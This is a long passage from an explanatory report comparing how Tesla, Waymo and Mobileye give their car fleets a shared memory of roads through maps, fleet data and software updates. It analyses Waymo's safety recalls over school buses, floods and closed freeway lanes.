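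According to IT之家, the cars will automatically record travel speeds, stop signs, traffic lights and car parks. The outlet also says the maps could mark potholes, blind exits and dangerous junctions, but this appears to be its own suggestion. Elluswamy did not promise this in the remarks it quoted.

Tesla had changed its mind about maps before. Lambert recalled that in 2015 the company said it had begun making high-precision maps from customers' driving, with "100 times the level of granularity" of standard navigation. That year Teslarati described how Autopilot could drive on a road without clear lane markings by using information from Teslas that had driven there earlier. By 2019 Musk had turned against high-precision maps. At Tesla's Autonomy Day, he said the company had tried high-precision lane maps, and he argued for years that self-driving systems that rely on maps are brittle.

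He called such a system brittle because it works until the road changes and then fails badly. If a car steers by stored lane lines and a road crew moves the lanes overnight, the car's precise stored lines no longer match the road. A car that detects the lanes with its cameras can follow the new ones immediately.

Cameras can't supply all the information a car needs, however. A car that turns out of a side street may travel some distance before it passes a speed limit sign. The limit already applies, but the car can know it only from an earlier visit, by that car or another. The entrance to a car park may be around the corner, out of the cameras' view. All three of the shareholder's complaints at least sometimes involve this kind of information.

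Lambert called the new plan "a notable shift" and wrote that Tesla's fleet was now doing the same job as Waymo's cars. He expected Tesla's supporters to reply that Waymo uses lidar to build HD maps for driving, whereas Tesla's maps are less detailed and serve a different purpose. He dismissed that objection, arguing that both companies end up making maps.

The reply is stronger than that, because errors in the two kinds of map are not equally dangerous. If a navigation map puts the entrance to a car park on the wrong street, the car takes a wrong turn, but its cameras still keep it in its lane. An error in stored lane lines can be much more dangerous for a car that steers by them. Musk seems to have objected to precise lane maps as a basis for steering, but not to maps in general. In April 2020, a year after Autonomy Day, he wrote "This will happen" in response to the idea of building maps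 from fleet data, according to XAutoWorld's *Tesla will build its own maps using driving data from the fleet*.

But Tesla's maps already do more than choose the route. The new maps are also supposed to correct speed limits, which affect how fast the car drives. The driving network also appears to use map data directly, since Tesla's December 2024 notes listed a more efficient representation of "maps and navigation inputs" among its upcoming improvements. If a town cuts a limit from 50 to 30 and the map isn't updated, the network may get 50 from the map and 30 from the sign, and its training determines which one it follows. So a milder form of the brittleness Musk described could return.

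Tesla has partly reversed its position. It now accepts that its cars need a detailed shared memory of places, and that the maps it gets from other companies are not good enough, but nothing it announced in October suggests that its cars will steer by stored lane lines.

### What version 15 remembers

The first customers got part of the new system a month after the earnings call. Version 15.0.1 went first to recent Model Y cars in the United States and Canada, and on November 22 almost none of the fleet had it, Schock reported in *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (2026). A week later, Tesla was planning a wide release by the end of the year, according to Schock's *FSD 15 ist da* (2026). What follows therefore applies to a small number of cars so far.

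Nedelea reported that version 15's navigation so far learns from other Teslas' routes only at the start and end of a trip, and that Tesla intends to extend this to whole routes. Suppose 40 Teslas have driven to a hospital whose map pin is on the main road, and 34 of them went on to a car park behind it. A system that compares those trips can send the next car to the car park, even if nobody added the entrance to a map. But if most of the 34 drivers were staff with a pass for the gate, the system could send visitors to a car park they can't enter.

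Parking memory is specific to each owner. Musk promised in June 2026 that FSD would remember parking preferences at places such as home, the office and school, and a release later that year stored a preferred position for each destination. In August Hasler, whose car had version 14.3.7, still could not choose a particular space or have the car park in his garage. Version 15 can show several parking options on arrival and uses the owner's parking history to help pick one. When the Tesla enthusiast Sawyer Merritt tried version 15, he could see the space FSD had selected, but tapping a different one did nothing. He had to take over, select the space, and switch FSD back on.

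Tesla's summer 2026 update also added a memory of the owner's usual routes. When the car plans a trip, it gives priority to roads the owner has driven before, IT之家 reported. The feature developed from one introduced in 2022 that offered up to three alternative routes.

The speed-camera memory is the simplest, because the software only has to recognise the camera and count the driver's overrides. It records the driver's preference at that place and adds no information about the road. After two overrides at the same camera, the car stops slowing down there, even if the driver overrode it in order to speed.

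It is unclear where Tesla keeps these memories or how an owner can delete them. Nedelea's account of the release covers neither question. Tesla was more specific about other data in its December 2024 notes, where it told owners that pictures taken to check for dirty cameras stay in the car, unless the owner's data-sharing settings allow otherwise, and that the car deletes them after two days.

Route learning combines trips by different owners, so the information has to leave the car and pass through Tesla's servers. Once Tesla has combined a trip with thousands of others, an owner may have no separate entry to delete. Parking history and speed-camera preferences could be stored only in the car, but Tesla could also attach them to the owner's account. An owner who buys a second Tesla could test this by checking whether their usual space at the office carries over. If it does, wiping the old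 car would not be enough to erase the memory.

Tesla says version 15 is better at spotting potholes and that the car should avoid deep standing water, but both claims concern detection. Tesla does not appear to have published anything showing that FSD stores the position of a detected pothole, sends it to other cars, or uses it on a later trip. The 2022 suspension note comes closest, but it describes rough sections of road rather than individual holes.

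### What a Tesla remembers in December 2026

| Memory | Whose experience it uses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Radar whitelist (2016) | Many cars | Data collection announced for release; effect on braking unclear; no use without radar |
| Shared "micro maps" of potholes (2020) | Many cars | Promised |
| Rough-road map for the suspension (2022) | Many cars | Shipped for cars with adaptive suspension; present coverage unclear |
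| Road closures (2024) | Many cars | Shipped; rules for reopening a road unclear |
| Preferred routes (2026) | The owner | Shipped |
| Routes at the start and end of trips (2026) | Many cars | Shipped to the first version 15 customers; whole routes promised |
| Parking history (2026) | The owner | Shipped; storage and deletion unclear |
| Speed-camera preference (2026) | The owner | Shipped to the first version 15 customers; storage and deletion unclear |

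A Tesla with the latest software can remember where its owner likes to park, which roads the owner prefers, and which speed cameras to ignore. It can get road closures, speed limits and the usual way into a destination from other Teslas. It is not known to remember potholes in a form that FSD can use for steering. If it hits a pothole on Mill Street today, it may avoid it tomorrow because its cameras detect it in time or because its owner takes over. If it has adaptive suspension and enough Teslas have already reported a rough road there, it may also raise itself before it arrives. Otherwise, it is likely to approach the pothole as if it had never hit it.

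## Waymo's shared map and how its cars keep it current

Waymo's cars drive with the kind of detailed map that Musk called brittle. The company has made its own maps since its early years as a Google project, and it still defends them. In August 2026 Waymo wrote that its cars treat the HD map as "another input", like the sensors, but one "acting as a mental memory". Every car in the fleet carries a copy, so a new car has the same stored information about a junction as one that has crossed it a thousand times.

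### What the map contains

In a safety report, Waymo (2020) listed the main features on its map: the shape of the road, kerbs and pavements, lane markings, crosswalks, traffic lights and stop signs. Potholes are not on the list, although Waymo now reports those it finds to cities and to Waze.

The map also includes traffic rules. San Francisco has Safety Zones, where passengers get on and off buses and streetcars. Unless a sign says otherwise, a car may not pass a bus stopped near one at more than 10 miles an hour. Waymo described adding these zones to the map, because a car could not detect the rule from its surroundings alone.

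To map a new area, Waymo staff drive sensor-equipped cars down each street while the lidar builds a three-dimensional picture. Waymo then adds lane lines, speed limits and traffic signals, and tests the map before sending it to the fleet. A 2026 Waymo job advert for a Staff Software Engineer / Technical Lead Manager describes the work as a combination of automatic and manual techniques.

A car also works out where it is by comparing the map with its sensor data, rather than relying on GPS. Waymo doesn't publish the calculation, but the usual method starts with a guess based on the car's last position and its movement since. If the map shows a kerb 2.1 metres to the right of the guessed position, but the lidar measures 1.8 metres, the car is probably 30 centimetres further right than the guess. The software makes the same comparison for thousands of points on walls, poles and kerbs, then chooses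 the position and heading with the smallest total of squared mismatches.

This comparison can also show that the road has changed. If every feature is off by 30 centimetres in the same direction, the car has misjudged its position. If the walls and poles line up and only the kerb is off, someone has probably moved the kerb. To detect changes reliably, the system also has to account for parked cars and sensor noise.

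### When the sensors and the map disagree

At a junction, a Waymo car can detect a vehicle approaching from the side. It usually can't read that vehicle's stop sign, which faces the other way, but it can look the sign up in the map. If the other vehicle is going too fast to stop, the Waymo can react before it enters the junction.

When the road has changed, live sensing has to overrule the map. Waymo hasn't explained how its networks weigh the two, but some invented figures show how a prior should work. Suppose a lane is closed on one night in 200. The perception software reports a row of cones across it in 95% of closures, and by mistake on one open night in 1,000. After such a report,

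odds that the lane is closed = (1/199) × (0.95/0.001) ≈ 4.8 to 1

or about 83%. One clear sighting therefore outweighs a map entry that is right 199 nights out of 200. A single cone beside the kerb is weaker evidence. If the software detects one in half of all closures and on 5% of open nights, the chance that the lane is closed is still only about 5%.

A car can overrule its map most easily when doing so makes it more cautious. For example, it can always slow down for an object that isn't on the map. Overruling the map is harder when roadworks allow something it forbids, for instance when cones lead traffic across the centre line. The car then has to rely on its sensors instead of the map, and a mistake could put it in front of oncoming traffic. Waymo's cars have a separate validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, but Waymo hasn't said how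 this layer handles a rule that roadworks have suspended.

A road can also match the map and still be a bad choice. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle that leaves enough room to pass. In that situation, a model trained to interpret unusual scenes can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

### From a mismatch to a corrected map

In its original post on maps, from September 2020, Waymo wrote that when a car detects a changed road, it reroutes, uploads the data automatically and shares the change with the operations centre and the rest of the fleet "in real time". In its safety report from the same month, Waymo described an extra step, in which the car alerts the operations centre so that it can inform other cars. Sharing the change through the centre could be almost as fast, unless a person has to approve it.

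The real-time claim seems to concern changes that a car can drive around, such as a closed road. Waymo described more permanent changes separately, such as a new crosswalk or an extra lane, and promised only to update the map "quickly and efficiently". Its mapping team checks some changes before the fleet gets them. Taking more care over permanent changes makes sense because a false report of a closure may send a few cars on a detour, but if a stop sign were wrongly removed from the map, every car that relied on it could be at risk until someone corrected the map.

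*Reporting road event data and sharing with other vehicles* (Fairfield, Herbach and colleagues, 2021), a Waymo patent, describes a fuller design for temporary changes. It proposes collecting cars' reports in a separate "driving information map". Each report can carry a confidence level, based partly on the type of hazard and on how accurate that car's earlier reports were. The system accepts some high-confidence reports automatically. For others, it can wait for more cars to report the same thing, show the video to a human operator, or send a second car to look. It then sends each car only the reports near its position or planned route.

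This design also covers when to remove a report. A street closed for a parade reopens on the map at a set time, perhaps with a margin. Nobody can predict when a crew will clear a crash, so that report stays until a car or another source confirms that the road is open. The inventors first applied for a patent on the idea in 2014, but a patent doesn't show that Waymo built the system.

Waymo was still working on this problem in 2026. It also advertised for a *Product Manager, Mapping (Real-time Disruptions)* to combine the cars' observations with data from local authorities and other companies, and to weigh trustworthy sources against fresher but less thoroughly checked ones. The engineering advert was for someone to lead a new team that would work on change detection and respond quickly to signals from the fleet. The adverts suggest that the system was unfinished, but they don't disprove the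 2020 claim, because a larger fleet needs better tools.

Remote staff can help when a car's software is uncertain about a change in the road. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of an unusual arrangement of cones, where the car can send staff a question about which lane is closed. Staff can view the car's cameras, mark a lane as closed or suggest a path, and the driving software decides whether to follow the advice. They do not watch the roads continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Waymo doesn't say whether it adds their answers to the shared map, which would let later cars use them without sending the same question.

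Waymo has not published how long a change takes to reach other cars, how many changes its staff check, or how often the map is wrong. It said in 2026 that an AI-driven mapping system keeps the maps "continuously updated", but gave no figures. Even with continuous updates, the map of a particular street could be a day out of date.

### A lane closed overnight by cones

Suppose a crew closes the right lane of a two-lane, one-way street at 11 p.m., and a hundred Waymo cars use the street by 5:30 a.m., or about one every four minutes.

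The first car arrives at 11:04 with a map that shows both lanes open. It has to detect the cones and merge left in time. Waymo says it prepares its cars for cones of all colours and sizes, and for roadworks that lack proper signs. If the layout is confusing, the car can send a request for help to remote staff. The car then uploads what it detected.

If the first car's report reaches the second car within those four minutes, the second car can move left early at 11:08, even if a bus is hiding the cones. If the report is still waiting to be checked, the second car has no more information than the first one had. Either way, it can confirm the closure. With the figures used earlier, a second independent sighting would raise the odds of a closure from 4.8:1 to about 4,500:1. This overstates the increase, because both cars run the same software and could make the same mistake.

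The second car might also receive a manoeuvre for getting past the cones. In an example from Fairfield and colleagues, a car meets a temporary stop sign, a "Lane Closed" sign and a construction vehicle. A remote operator checks the video to confirm that the left lane is clear, the car passes, and the system stores the manoeuvre for other cars. Each later car still has to check for traffic, since the left lane may no longer be clear.

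The crew removes the cones at 5 a.m., half an hour before the hundredth car arrives. Dozens of cars may have confirmed the closure by then, but all their reports are out of date. If the closure has expired on the shared map, the hundredth car has the right information. If not, the car may keep left even though the right lane is empty. This mistake is fairly easy to correct, because a car in the left lane can observe that the right lane is clear. If the crew had closed the whole street, Waymo would have the same problem as Tesla in finding out that it had reopened. The patent proposes sending a car there that has no assigned route.

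If all this works, the map at 6 a.m. is the same as it was the evening before, because the closure was temporary, so any lasting benefit has to come from training on the recordings.

### Whether the map is worth its cost

In poor visibility, a car can use its map to locate lanes whose lines it can't detect, but it still has to detect anyone standing in them. In early 2023, very heavy fog in San Francisco's Balboa Terrace neighbourhood caused problems for Waymo's cars despite their maps. Waymo later tested newer software on the same situation and reported that it could handle the fog.

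The map is more clearly useful for signs that the sensors can't detect, such as a stop sign behind a parked lorry. Waymo also says maps give it a head start on validation, so it can offer driverless rides from the first trip. Engineers can use a map of a new district to look for awkward junctions and test them in simulation before any passenger reaches them.

The main safety objection is that maps go out of date. Waymo replies that the map and the sensors back each other up. Suppose the sensors miss one stop sign in 1,000 and the map is wrong about one in 1,000. If the errors were independent, both would fail at one sign in a million. But roadworks can cause both errors at once, by making the map wrong and filling the street with odd signs and half-hidden markings. The map and sensors are therefore most likely to fail together where the car most needs a backup. Closures have caused Waymo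 trouble, including a 2026 recall over software that, according to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, could let cars enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed.

Critics can also ask whether a car that drives safely when its map is wrong needs the map at all, and Waymo's own research gives them some support. EMMA, an experimental Waymo model, plans a path from camera images and ordinary route directions, without an HD map. It achieved leading results on a set of recorded drives, according to a conference organiser's summary of a talk (AI Engineer, 2025). But EMMA is not the system in Waymo's taxis, and a good score on recordings doesn't show that it could run a taxi service. Waymo's current driving model can also produce HD maps from live sensor data, which might eventually make the stored map less important.

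For now, Waymo's safety record is the best argument for its approach. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. But that result comes from the whole system, including the lidar, and Waymo does not appear to have published a test of how much worse its cars drive without the map. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai argued that better AI can't fully make up for a missing map. Axios gave weight to Waymo's experience but did not treat it as settling the debate.

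The map also limits where the cars can go, because Waymo's software plans routes only within the area that Waymo has mapped in detail and approved. In October 2026, its Las Vegas service covered 24 square miles. A Tesla owner can use FSD on roads Tesla never surveyed, as long as the owner supervises. The map only partly explains this difference, since any driverless service needs approval for the places where it runs.

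The cost objection has become weaker as Waymo has grown. In May 2024 its cars were driving without anyone at the wheel in four cities. By September 2026 the public service had reached 14, as Holt reported in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (2026). The next month, Waymo announced it would add nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week. If each square mile holds 20 miles of street and Waymo's staff drive each street four times, surveying that area would take 20,000 miles of driving, which ten cars could finish in 20 days at 100 miles a day each.

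That rough estimate leaves out processing and checking, whose cost Waymo doesn't disclose. Waymo's growth shows that a company can expand to many cities using detailed maps, but the maps may be expensive and Waymo may be willing to pay for them. Entering a new city can still take years. Waymo aims to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028, but mapping may not be the cause of the wait, because Waymo also has to set up local facilities there.

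Maintaining the map is a continuing expense, but the taxis do some of the work while carrying passengers. In February 2026 they were driving more than 4 million miles a week. Even if Waymo's territory contained 40,000 miles of street, they would cover each mile an average of 100 times a week. But the traffic is very uneven. Taxis may drive down a busy downtown road thousands of times a week and a quiet dead end only once, so a new stop sign on the dead end could go unnoticed for days.

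## Waymo's recalls as a test of whether a fleet learns from its mistakes

Waymo publishes little about how quickly its cars benefit from each other's experience, but it has to report safety defects to NHTSA. Its reports give the number of vehicles, the fault, the remedy and a dated list of events, so they show how long it took for one car's error to change the behaviour of the rest. Waymo owns the cars and carries out these recalls by changing their software, their map or the places where they may drive, without bringing them back to a garage. Because Waymo writes the reports and chooses which events to list, they are better evidence of when things happened than of how often something goes wrong.

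### A pole in an alley

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 miles an hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a crash required four conditions at once. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface. The perception software had given the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The pole was in the car's intended path, and the car had no other nearby object to steer around. Yellow stripes on both sides of the alley marked the path for vehicles, according to The Robot Report, a robotics news site.

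Waymo began producing map updates on the day of the crash and started installing new software eight days later. By June 6, sixteen days after the crash, all 672 cars had both. The map update added a hard edge beside poles that Waymo knew about, and the software update changed how cars respond to any pole.

One minor crash led Waymo to change every car in about two weeks, and none of the three later recalls described here involves a pole. But this was an easy case, because a collision clearly shows that something went wrong, and poles stay in place, so Waymo could look for similar ones on its map.

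### A software release that made cars pass school buses

Central updates can also spread a fault. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars also have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature began to conflict with the stopping rule when a software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus would sometimes drive on to get out of the bus's way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

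This is the "whack-a-mole problem" that Elluswamy described at Tesla. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. On September 22 its monitoring detected the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus, then continued while the stop arm was still out. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo approved an urgent fix on October 30 and installed it between November 5 and 17.

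Waymo corrected the last car eight weeks after the first known event. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week that autumn, so the cars covered some 16 million miles in that time, most of them with the fault. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions. In its filing, Waymo mentioned no limits on where or when the cars could drive while the engineers worked, such as keeping them away from school-bus routes at the start and end of the school day.

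The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The Robot Report wrote that five of the cases came after Waymo had told the district that software updates would solve the problem. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, because Waymo took 12 days to install it.

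That can't explain the incidents of January 12 and 14, 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating, because every car had had the fix for about two months by then. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

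The review does not establish that the fix failed, and NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police can issue a citation only if someone notices the car. Even by Waymo's account, citations continued for about four months after the last car got the fix. The fix addressed one reason the cars drove past buses, and there may have been others.

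### Floodwater that the car detected

Waymo's fastest response was to a flood. On April 20, 2026, an empty car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo set new limits that same day on where its cars could drive, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and applied them to all 3,791 vehicles. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

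Waymo could do this in hours because it did not have to correct the driving software. The cars had a shared record of roads to avoid in certain weather, though they were no better at judging water on April 21 than the day before. That record could include roads that no Waymo car had found flooded, since staff can work out from other evidence where water is likely to collect.

The April limits did not end the problem. By June, Waymo had paused service in several cities after its cars repeatedly came across flooded roads, and one car had spent close to an hour in floodwater in Atlanta, according to Carscoops' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Brain Can’t Spot A Closed Freeway*. The limits applied only to faster roads and depended on someone predicting the flood, so a car on a slower street or in an unexpected storm still had to assess the water itself. In May, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.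 NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the remedy, and it is unclear whether Waymo has filed one.

### Closed freeways, day by day

The June 2026 freeway recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles, is the most revealing of the four because the cars repeated the mistake several times while Waymo was trying to stop it. The dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What happened | What changed for the other cars |
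|---|---|---|
| April 11 | One car in Phoenix drives past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone | No change recorded |
| April 19 | Five cars in Phoenix do the same | No change recorded that day |
| April 20 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins reviewing all six events | Limits on freeway driving, until Waymo improves how its cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes | No change recorded that day |
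| May 19 | The committee meets again | Limits on freeway driving, until Waymo has found and dealt with the causes |
| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | The limits continue |
| June 16 | Waymo starts installing new software | Cars get better at recognising construction zones |
| June 25 | Freeway driving begins to resume | The limits start to lift |
| June 29 | The last car gets the new software | The whole fleet has the remedy |

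After April 11, the other cars seem to have received no information about the closure. The first car drove past the closure sign without recognising it and treated the ramp as open, so it had no closure to report. Waymo's staff may have noticed the event within days, but the company recorded no response before April 20.

On April 19, five more Waymo cars drove into construction zones with no warning from the first car. Waymo did not give the times or say whether all five entered the same zone. If they did, four of them repeated a mistake that another Waymo had made there earlier that day.

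From April 20, people at Waymo knew about the problem and could act on the whole fleet at once, but seven more cars entered closed lanes four weeks later. Those cars were on Bay Area freeways, so the limits must have been partial or already lifted by then. The Phoenix cars had passed signs at closed ramps, whereas the Bay Area cars were already on an open part of the freeway and moved between the cones into the closed lane beside them. Better information about closed ramps would not necessarily have helped the Bay Area cars.

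Waymo said the cars in the May events may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard. In the second case, a car might detect a slow lorry ahead and a row of cones to its side, and treat the gap between two cones as the safer way out. It could report the cones, but the report would help the next car only if that car's planning software treated a coned-off lane as forbidden even with a lorry in the way.

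On May 19 Waymo restricted freeway driving again, without waiting to find the cause. The company said it had done so voluntarily and had notified state and federal regulators (Quartz, 2026).

### Why one car's mistake did not warn the next

The Phoenix events suggest that a fleet can pass on only what some car or person has recognised, so a closure that goes unrecognised never reaches the shared map.

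The other recalls only partly fit this, because in all three cases the cars had most of the information they needed but used it badly. The car in San Antonio detected the water. The cars in Austin had often stopped or slowed for the bus before they drove on. In the alley, the perception software registered the pole but scored it as fairly harmless.

A broader version of the explanation fits all four recalls. The software that decides what a car does also decides whether anything has happened that is worth reporting. If it classifies a flooded lane as passable, nothing triggers a warning to the cars behind, even if it measured the water accurately. Evidence of the mistake then has to come from elsewhere. In these recalls, it came from a collision, Waymo's own monitoring, police citations and a school district's records.

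Of these, monitoring is the most promising, because it can work before anyone complains. It caught the school-bus event of September 22, which had not led to a citation. Waymo has not said whether the Critic, its drive-checking software, flagged the car that entered the closed ramp on April 11. A car that has missed a closure sign should soon encounter other clues, such as parked machinery, workers on foot and an absence of traffic. The June software slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone. Waymo could use the same detection to warn the next car before it reaches the ramp, although the company did not list this among the changes.

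Identical software adds a second problem, which is that the cars' errors tend to come in bursts. Suppose drivers wrongly enter a closed lane one time in 20, and each driver's mistake is independent of the others. The chance that seven in a row all enter is then

(1/20)⁷ ≈ 1 in 1.3 billion

If the mistake instead depends entirely on how the crew has arranged the cones, and one arrangement in 20 causes it every time, the chance that seven cars in a row enter is 1 in 20. Both groups make the same number of mistakes on average, but the cars with shared software make theirs in clusters, possibly before anyone at the company has reviewed the first one.

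The dates are consistent with this, since 12 of the 13 spring events happened on two days, but they don't prove it. A single closure on a busy freeway can expose many cars in one night, and both Phoenix dates fell on a weekend, when crews often close roads. It would help to know how many Waymo cars reached the same closures and handled them correctly, but Waymo has not published that number. If seven out of eight cars went through the cones on May 18, the software was failing at that layout almost every time. If it was seven out of 200, small differences, such as a lorry blocking the view of the cones, probably mattered more.

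### Why planned closures were not on the map

The Phoenix closures should have been easier to share, because no car had to discover them. Waymo described the construction zones as "pre-planned", so somebody knew about them in advance. If the map had marked the ramps as closed, the cars could have planned a route around them even if their software couldn't recognise the signs.

Waymo did not explain why this didn't happen. In April it promised better awareness of freeway closures, and in June it added measures to identify planned construction zones. These remedies suggest that it either had no dependable way of getting road authorities' plans into its cars or had one that missed these closures. Many authorities publish their plans electronically, but crews may start late, close a different ramp or cancel because of rain.

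Even if closure schedules are unreliable, Waymo has good reason to mark ramps as closed on its map during scheduled closures. Suppose half of all scheduled closures actually happen, and a car that reaches a closed ramp wrongly enters it one time in 20. If Waymo diverts 40 trips away from ramps with scheduled closures, 20 of those ramps will be closed, and the diversions will prevent, on average, one car from entering an area where people are working on foot. The other 20 trips will take a needless detour, and their passengers will perhaps arrive ten minutes late.

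Schedules would have helped less in May if the cars entered the closed lanes to avoid another hazard. They also don't cover crashes or unplanned police slowdowns.

### What central control makes possible

A person who drives into a closed lane may be more careful next time, but other drivers don't learn from it. Waymo changed the software in all 3,871 cars within 13 days. Waymo also doesn't have to worry about owners who never install the update, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* pointed out.

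Waymo can restrict service even faster. It did so on the day of the San Antonio flood and one day after the Bay Area closures. Restricting service is also a form of fleet learning, since one car's mistake changes what every other car does, and it works even before Waymo knows what caused the mistake. On May 19, Waymo had not yet established why seven cars had driven between the cones, but it could reduce the chance of another car doing the same that night.

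A restriction is crude because it also rules out trips the cars would have driven safely. Waymo has a commercial reason to lift it quickly, and the cars then depend on whatever engineers have fixed in the meantime. The May events followed the April limits, even though the cars had gone four weeks without a known closure event.

The spring events caused no reported injuries. Besides the drop in injury-causing crashes, Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. These figures are consistent with the recalls. A fault that appears once in millions of miles hardly affects a crash rate, especially if the cars happen to avoid crashing each time, but it will keep recurring in a fleet that drives millions of miles a week.

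### The freeway problem returns

The June software was a more thorough remedy than the April measures. It made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones priority over other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down if they might already be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. On November 6 Waymo updated the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but a few days later three cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones, according to Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Rivers dates those entries to November 9, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places them on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to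 overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones and noted that they had continued after Waymo took corrective action in response to the events of May 18. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets as well. On November 19 it filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of the month it still had no permanent fix.

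The June remedy may have helped. Waymo listed no closed-lane events between late June and the end of September, although it may have omitted some from those months. Its fleet had also grown, and the November recall covers a newer generation of the driving system that the June recall left out. Without the number of freeway miles driven, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the rate of these mistakes rose or fell. But three cars made the same kind of error on one day, three days after an update meant to make such encounters rarer. That is strong evidence that the fleet had not reliably learned to stay out of coned-off lanes.

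The autumn events also caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Together with the spring events, that makes at least 24 entries into closed roads or lanes without a reported injury. But this record can't rule out an injury risk of nearly 12% per entry. Even at 12%, 24 entries in a row would pass without an injury about one time in 20.

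California will lift its ban when Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action, which will be hard to do with driving data alone. In February, Waymo reported driving 4 million miles a week. At that pace, eight incidents in just over five weeks is about one per 2.6 million miles, counting all kinds of driving. To be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below that, Waymo would need to drive about 8 million similar miles without an incident. Its cars could normally do that in two weeks, but the ban covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo can't drive the freeway portion of those miles in California. It will have to rely on simulation, closed courses or freeways in other states.

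## Mobileye's map built from how people drive

Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance cameras, chips and software to carmakers, builds its map from cars it doesn't own, most of them private cars driven by people. Waymo, by contrast, has its own staff survey the areas where it runs taxis. Mobileye calls its system Road Experience Management, or REM, and the map the Roadbook. Mobileye announced the project in 2015, and cars from BMW, Nissan and Volkswagen began sending data in 2018, according to *CES 2021*, Schultz's (2021) live blog of a talk by Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua. A trip in a BMW can help a Volkswagen stay in its lane, as long as both carmakers use Mobileye's technology and take part.

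Shashua argued in that 2021 talk that AI could already detect other road users almost as well as people can, but could not yet work out lanes, signals and right of way from the sensors alone. Tesla's cars have since improved a lot without such a map. Mobileye's Nimrod Nehushtan gave a more lasting reason for the map in *The road to the future of mobility is being mapped by REM™* (2023). He said that people drive more safely on roads they know, and that the map gives a car this "preexisting memory" of roads it has never driven.

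### From the camera to the map

In each car, software picks out signs, lane markings, kerbs and crosswalks in the front camera's images. It also works out the path the car took. *Virtual Stop Line Mapping and Navigation* (Eshet and Braunstein, 2021), a Mobileye patent application, describes one way to work out this path. The software measures how points in the image shift from frame to frame, combines this with the car's speed and motion-sensor readings, and joins the short movements into a curve. Small errors add up, but over about 100 metres the curve is accurate enough for steering. Mobileye may not use every method the application describes.

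The car then uploads a summary instead of video. Mobileye's *REM™ Gives Our Autonomous Vehicles the HD Maps They Need* (2021) gives the summary's size as 10 kilobytes per kilometre. A car that covers 20,000 kilometres in a year would send 200 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of high-definition video.

The patent application gives example figures that show how so little data can describe a road. In the finished map, a road sign takes 38 bytes, enough for its size, type and position, so twenty signs per kilometre take 760 bytes. The path for one lane, stored as a series of smooth curves, takes about 1,900 bytes per kilometre. Together, the signs and path take less than 3 kilobytes per kilometre, which leaves room for lane edges and traffic lights.

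The disadvantage is that nobody can check the summary against the original images. If the software in the car mistakes a billboard for a road sign, Mobileye's servers receive only the mistake. Tesla can run a better network over an old clip and correct the label, whereas Mobileye has to wait for another car to pass. (Mobileye says it anonymises the data, but a record of where a car went can be sensitive even without pictures.)

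The servers first line up drives by different cars. One car might measure 200 metres between two signs while another measures 204 because its speed sensor reads slightly high. Eshet and Braunstein propose choosing one drive as the reference, matching the signs, and shifting or stretching the other drives to fit. The servers can then compare the two paths even though neither car knew its exact position.

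Next, the servers group the paths by direction and lane, then average each group to get the line that vehicles usually follow, called the driven path. The grouping has to come first because if half the cars pass a traffic island on the left and half on the right, the average of all their paths would run straight through the island.

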